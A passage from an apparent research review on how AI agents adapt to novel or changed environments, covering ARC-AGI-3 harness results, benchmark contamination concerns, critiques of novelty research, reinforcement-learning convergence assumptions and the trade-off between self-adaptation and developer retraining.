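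The unchecked version, in the last row, scored lowest, below even the version with no program. Following a program without checking it may be worse than using loose notes, though a six-point gap over ten games is weak evidence for that. The cause is clearer in the logs from the second level of LS20, where the agent has to refuel at stations that each work only once. The unchecked version assumed it could reuse them, made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of its moves came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed.

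Search reduced the number of moves needed even when the agent's program was right. At the start of level 5 of LS20, the program in the version without search passed all 252 checks against past moves, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 moves. The complete version took 65. In CN04, where pieces have to fit together without overlapping, the agent with prose notes kept revisiting the same rules and needed 1,219 moves for one level, compared with 279 for the agent with a program.

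Replaying the record helps keep the agent from forgetting what it observed earlier. In one game without this step, a revision improved predictions on the current level but reduced agreement with the whole record from 97.7% to 65.2%. However, replay could hinder the agent after a true novelty, such as a change in the game's rules. If the yellow key opened the door for ten episodes and then stopped working, no program with a single fixed rule for that key could match the whole record. The model would have to write a rule that changes at a certain point, which the program's internal state allows, or set aside the old record. Schema's tests include no such reversal, so it isn't known how readily a model would do either.

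Harnesses other than Schema have also achieved very high scores on these games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%, and *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on 23 of the 25 games and at least 97.6% on the other two.

### General adaptation or practice on the genre?

All three harness results come from games that anyone could study. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after these games, so their training data may include material about them. Hiding the benchmark's name doesn't rule this out, because a model could still recognise a game by its appearance or behaviour.

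Keeping the games secret stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on similar games. The developer can have a model generate similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while working on them, although its prompt didn't say which number stood for which colour.

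In *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 candidate games using ARC Prize's own engine. The same model then solved all 112 levels it played in the new games, which is evidence against it having only memorised the public games. However, several of the new games are versions of well-known puzzles, and a model may find games easier when agents running on the same model designed them.

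The timing of training data provides better evidence for general ability. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data end before the benchmark's release score at most 30% with the official harness. That presumably includes Claude Opus 5. If so, most of the rise from 0.5% to 30% didn't come from published discussions or recordings of the full set, though three preview games had been public since July 2025, and developers could have trained their models on games they made themselves. The same argument can't be made for Astra's further rise without knowing when its training data end.

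Other benchmarks test models on hidden rules in different formats. *Witness* (2026) offers puzzle environments inspired by the 2016 video game The Witness. DiG-bench, on which Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema, uses text games whose states are short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. In one game, the player asks whether chosen strings satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. With a basic harness, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games at medium effort and 19 at maximum effort. With Schema, it won 19 and 21 respectively, and the number of lives lost at medium effort fell from 96 to 34.

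DiG-bench appeared in August 2026, weeks before Astra, so Astra was probably trained on it little, if at all. The DiG-bench results suggest that the ability to discover rules extends beyond coloured grids. They also suggest that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 overstate that ability, since Astra at medium effort lost almost half of the text games. The harnesses differ, so the comparison is approximate.

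Practice on the genre may therefore have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. Both explanations are limited because the two benchmarks use small, orderly worlds and let the player think for as long as it likes between moves. *Algebraic World Model* needed a median of ten rules to describe a public game. A delivery robot's environment or a company's computer network has far more rules, and some of them change while the agent is thinking.

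### A new game and a broken habit

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not predict how well an agent copes when a familiar task changes. GPT-6 Astra scored high on ARC-AGI-3, but in *SWE-Shift* it kept only 30% of its successes when a coding task changed partway through. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, yet it solved 74.5% of the altered tasks in the largest of AGNI's three sets. Differences in harnesses and scoring explain some of this contrast, but the two kinds of test also require different skills. A player in a new game expects surprises and explores from the first move, whereas an agent with a familiar task must first notice that its usual method has stopped working.

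The refuelling stations in LS20 combine the two. The agent kept acting on a belief about the stations after the game had contradicted it, much as Grok-4.20 repeated commands that had already failed. Schema prevented this by stopping the plan at the first wrong prediction, so the harness detected the error and the model only had to find out what was wrong. This method depends on a program that predicts the whole next picture, which is possible for a grid of 4,096 cells. On a real computer, much of the output is unpredictable even when nothing important has changed, so a harness that stopped at every mismatch would rarely finish a plan.

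## Why has adaptation received less attention than in-distribution performance?

The yearly ARC-AGI-3 competition drew 4,923 teams, so learning in unfamiliar environments does get attention. Still, several researchers who work on novelty say their problem gets too little. They make different versions of this complaint, and some are better supported than others.

### What the critics say is missing

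Balloch's thesis makes the most direct claim, though a narrow one, that online test-time adaptation is "a mostly unstudied area" in interactive settings. In this kind of adaptation, a trained model adjusts to a new task while it is already in use and its performance counts. According to Balloch, most research on this and closely related problems leaves out sequential decision making. Researchers have studied changing environments throughout the history of reinforcement learning, but Balloch considers the recent deep learning work either purely theoretical or of limited use.

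Langley argued in 2019 that many lines of research each cover only part of the problem, and that nobody had combined the abilities they study in one agent. For example, work on detecting change in data streams mostly concerns classification, and systems that transfer expertise to a new situation do so after someone has told them about the change. This criticism is now partly out of date, since HYDRA combines monitoring, diagnosis and repair.

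The third complaint is about testing. Mayank Kejriwal, who also led the study of fixed game strategies, made it with colleagues in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They divide open-world learning into three levels, as Cohen (2024) reports in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* A weak system detects unexpected events, a semi-strong one can also characterise them, and a strong one adapts to them in real time. Kejriwal objects that developers usually know the benchmarks in advance, so the tests contain little that is truly unexpected. DARPA has run blind tests, but he considers such tests neither widespread nor stringent enough.

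The claim that adaptation has been neglected rests on expert judgement. Balloch and Langley draw on their knowledge of the literature, without figures on papers, benchmark users or research funding, and Cohen reports no such figures from Kejriwal. A good count would be difficult because people have studied the problem under many names. Clary lists open-world learning, transfer learning, concept drift and statistical relational learning. A search for "novelty adaptation" would miss most of this work, while a search for all the names would include much work on classifiers that never act and on agents whose designers knew the new task beforehand.

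The 2025 journal issue that Holder and colleagues introduce has eight papers on open-world AI. Two are about classification, one is about answering questions on visual scenes, and one is about transport networks. The other four are about agents that act, and all four came from teams in the SAIL-ON programme. Eight papers are too few to represent the field, but they are consistent with Balloch's narrow claim. They also suggest that research on acting agents depended heavily on one funder, whose programme ended in 2023.

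### Where the attention has gone

Open worlds have long had prominent advocates. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, recalls that two presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave their addresses on the subject, Eric Horvitz in 2008 and Dietterich in 2016. But the methods in Dietterich's address were robust optimisation, objectives that account for risk, and anomaly detection. These help a system withstand or notice a change rather than learn a new way to act.

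Problems related to novelty adaptation have also received substantial public funding and publication space. Holder and colleagues mention a 2022 symposium on open worlds with 22 papers, and special issues on open-world pattern recognition and lifelong learning. They also describe two research programmes besides SAIL-ON: Lifelong Learning Machines, which addressed catastrophic forgetting among other problems, and Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning, which studied agents that learn from one another's experience. In lifelong learning, however, the changes are typically more gradual and stay within what the agent can already handle.

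Extensive research on generalisation in reinforcement learning can also reveal little about how agents recover from a sudden change. Benchmarks such as Procgen mostly test zero-shot generalisation to unfamiliar situations, and the rules stay the same.

Interest in agents that act has grown, though. When Goel and colleagues introduced NovelGridworlds in 2021, they knew of no other environment with a tool for injecting novelties. NovGrid, NovPhy and NovelGym followed within three years. *PokerOWL*, which presents a poker environment for the same purpose, says that earlier open-world research was largely limited to areas such as anomaly detection and concept drift, but that work on agents has since attracted much interest.

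Research on adaptation has grown most for language-model agents. Singh and colleagues cite seven papers from 2026 alone that test how these agents handle changes. Two vary which tools are available, two change how the tools work, two alter the contents of the workspace, and one changes conditions while the agent runs. SWE-Shift and AdaExploreBench also belong to this group. Balloch described adaptation as "mostly unstudied" in late 2024, but that no longer fits language-model agents. It may still fit agents that have to relearn from their own experience over many attempts, because most of the 2026 tests measure whether a model with fixed weights can cope within a single attempt.

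### A theory in which learning ends

One proposed cause is that the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes the environment's rules stay the same. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers tend to treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, so they value algorithms that are guaranteed to converge. It recommends treating learning as adaptation instead, with agents that keep improving.

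*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) makes a related criticism of research on "open-ended" AI. Most of that research gives an agent a series of fixed environments that don't differ dramatically. Nobody expects an agent that has learned Go to move on to backgammon. Economists call a world "open" when events occur that have no statistical relationship to anything before them, and this meaning is much closer to novelty.

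The preference for convergence can directly slow adaptation. The usual proof that Q-learning converges requires the learning rate α to shrink towards zero, so that random outcomes eventually stop moving the estimates. If α is 1/n at the nth update, each estimate is the plain average of every target so far. Suppose the yellow key has been worth 0.9 in 1,000 attempts and then stops working. After k failures, its estimated value is

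0.9 × 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + k)

and the agent needs more than 2,000 failures before this drops below the blue key's 0.3. With α fixed at 0.1, it needed 11.

Deep reinforcement learning systems seldom follow that schedule, so the assumption of a fixed world is more a habit that shapes researchers' goals than a technical barrier. The habit has been productive because a fixed environment gives researchers a clear target, and many of the field's successes, such as those in board games, came from problems that fit the assumption well.

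Dropping the assumption completely would leave nothing to learn. For example, if the working key were random in every episode, experience would never improve an agent's first choice. Any useful theory must therefore assume some limit on how often or how much the environment changes. Balloch argues that the simplifying assumptions in general theories make them hard to apply to complex systems such as robots. The partial-restart algorithm, for instance, required users to specify in advance how much the environment could change.

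*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) extends the MDP so that the agent's awareness of its environment can grow. It proves a regret bound competitive with those of existing methods that never face unknown unknowns, but leaves continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot arm, to future work.

These difficulties explain the shortage of general algorithms better than the shortage of experiments. A researcher can run an experiment as simple as swapping two keys in MiniGrid without a theory of non-stationary environments. Balloch made the problem manageable by studying a single sudden change between two otherwise fixed environments.

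### The price of a surprise

Testing agents on novelty takes more work than ordinary testing. With a fixed test set, a laboratory can run its agent once and compare the score with published ones. In the Angry Birds experiment with 18 novelties, each agent had to play about 100,000 levels.

A surprise also loses its value as a test once it is public, because the next designer can prepare for it. Holder and colleagues say that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet, even in a simulator. Evaluators can keep their changes secret, but then reviewers have trouble checking the results. A researcher who needs to publish therefore has a reason to choose a familiar benchmark. This is an argument from incentives, and Holder and colleagues don't say how often the problem has prevented publication or discouraged researchers.

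Keeping test tasks unfamiliar is also getting easier. AGNI creates altered tasks automatically, so evaluators could replace a set that has become too well known. ARC Prize keeps 110 games private, and thousands of teams have accepted scores on games they can't inspect. Secret tests seem workable when one trusted organisation pays for them and runs them for everyone.

A harder problem to fix is that the people who build an agent usually also test it. Holder and colleagues argue that such experiments misrepresent what the agent can do in an open world and often lead to over-engineered systems that fail after deployment. Kejriwal thinks this can happen without intent to deceive, because developers who know a benchmark will build for it even if they don't realise it.

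Cohen says Kejriwal proposes separating builders from testers, as SAIL-ON did, and making this as standard as blind trials are in medicine. Kejriwal wants conferences, reviewers and funding agencies to require it. The US National Science Foundation already requires applicants to explain how they will manage their data, and under this proposal they would also have to explain how they will make their studies more robust.

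When researchers test their methods on their own test setups, agents can look more adaptive than they are, which makes the problem seem closer to being solved. This is at most an indirect cause of neglect, but it clearly persists as a weakness in the research. Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner on novelties from NovGrid, which they had built. Singh and colleagues used AGNI both to train their models and to test them. Both teams' comparisons between methods are still informative, but an outside team might have chosen changes that the methods handle less well.

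### Developers can do the adapting

Many deployed systems aren't supposed to adapt by themselves. Balloch notes that for most deep learning models, deployment counts as test time, so the model can't learn from what happens. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had played only a handful of games against people when a player known as MaNa found a strategy it couldn't counter. It could not learn from the defeat while it was deployed.

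The developers do the learning instead of the system, for example by retraining a recommender system once its performance has fallen far enough, or by updating a fleet of self-driving cars. Holder and colleagues don't count this as open-world AI, but the distinction may not matter to a company that wants its product to work.

Developers who pool data from many machines can also learn much faster than any single machine. Suppose a new kind of road marking appears, and each car encounters it once every 1,000 days on average. A fleet of 10,000 cars will record about 300 encounters in a month, while a single car would go nearly three years before its first. Developers can also test an update before releasing it, which a car that changes its own behaviour on the road can't easily do.

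Retraining the agent after each change works better when the update arrives quickly relative to the time between changes. Suppose the environment changes every D days, and the developers need T days to notice the change, collect data, retrain the agent and release the update. The deployed agent is out of date for a fraction T/D of the time. If each change lowers its success rate by 30 percentage points until the update arrives, the average loss is 30 × T/D points.

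| Time between changes | Average loss if an update takes a week | Average loss if an update takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 90 days | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 14 days | 15 points | 30 points, because the agent is always out of date |

The first row gives the strongest argument for the current allocation of research. If changes are rare and updates are quick, a small improvement in everyday performance is worth more than perfect adaptation. Training on more varied environments reduces the loss further because some changes then do little damage. For example, the robot trained on uneven ground in a simulator crossed mud without an update. Better general performance can also help. In AGNI's tests, GPT-5.5 was at or near the top on both the original and the altered tasks.

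Retraining is of little use for the system in the last row. Which row is realistic depends on how often disruptive changes occur in practice, which the critics don't establish. Langley says every fielded system will inevitably meet situations in which its knowledge is incomplete or wrong, but doesn't say how often.

### Systems that can't wait for an update

An average also doesn't distinguish permanent losses from recoverable ones. If a current dragged away Langley's underwater vehicle, an update a week later would not bring it back. It may be the only vehicle in the area, with no fleet to collect data. Balloch points out that even where retraining is possible, somebody has to decide how large a drop in performance should trigger it.

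Opponents can introduce changes as often as they like, which helps explain why a defence agency funded SAIL-ON. DOT&E, the US Defense Department's office for operational testing, says in its description of the programme that machines working with people in military settings must cope with fluid and novel situations. Holder and colleagues add that attackers can now use AI to search for weaknesses, which makes their methods harder to anticipate. Retraining may not keep up even when developers have time for it. KataGo was repeatedly retrained against new attackers and still lost most of its games to the next one.

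Some changes are too local for developers to handle. If a directory on one customer's computer is read-only, nobody will retrain a language model for that customer, and the job may be over in minutes. The agent has to solve the problem itself, and developers can only improve its general ability to do so in advance. For language model agents, there is some direct evidence about whether developers divide their effort well between this ability and in-distribution performance.

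When Singh and colleagues replaced half of the ordinary tasks with altered ones in one Qwen3-8B training run, success rose by 16.5 points on altered test tasks and fell by less than one point on the original ones. Producing the altered tasks took extra work by a much larger model, and the gain may be smaller for kinds of change that AGNI doesn't generate. But if a similar trade-off holds elsewhere, developers who train only on ordinary tasks give up a good deal of adaptability for very little in return.
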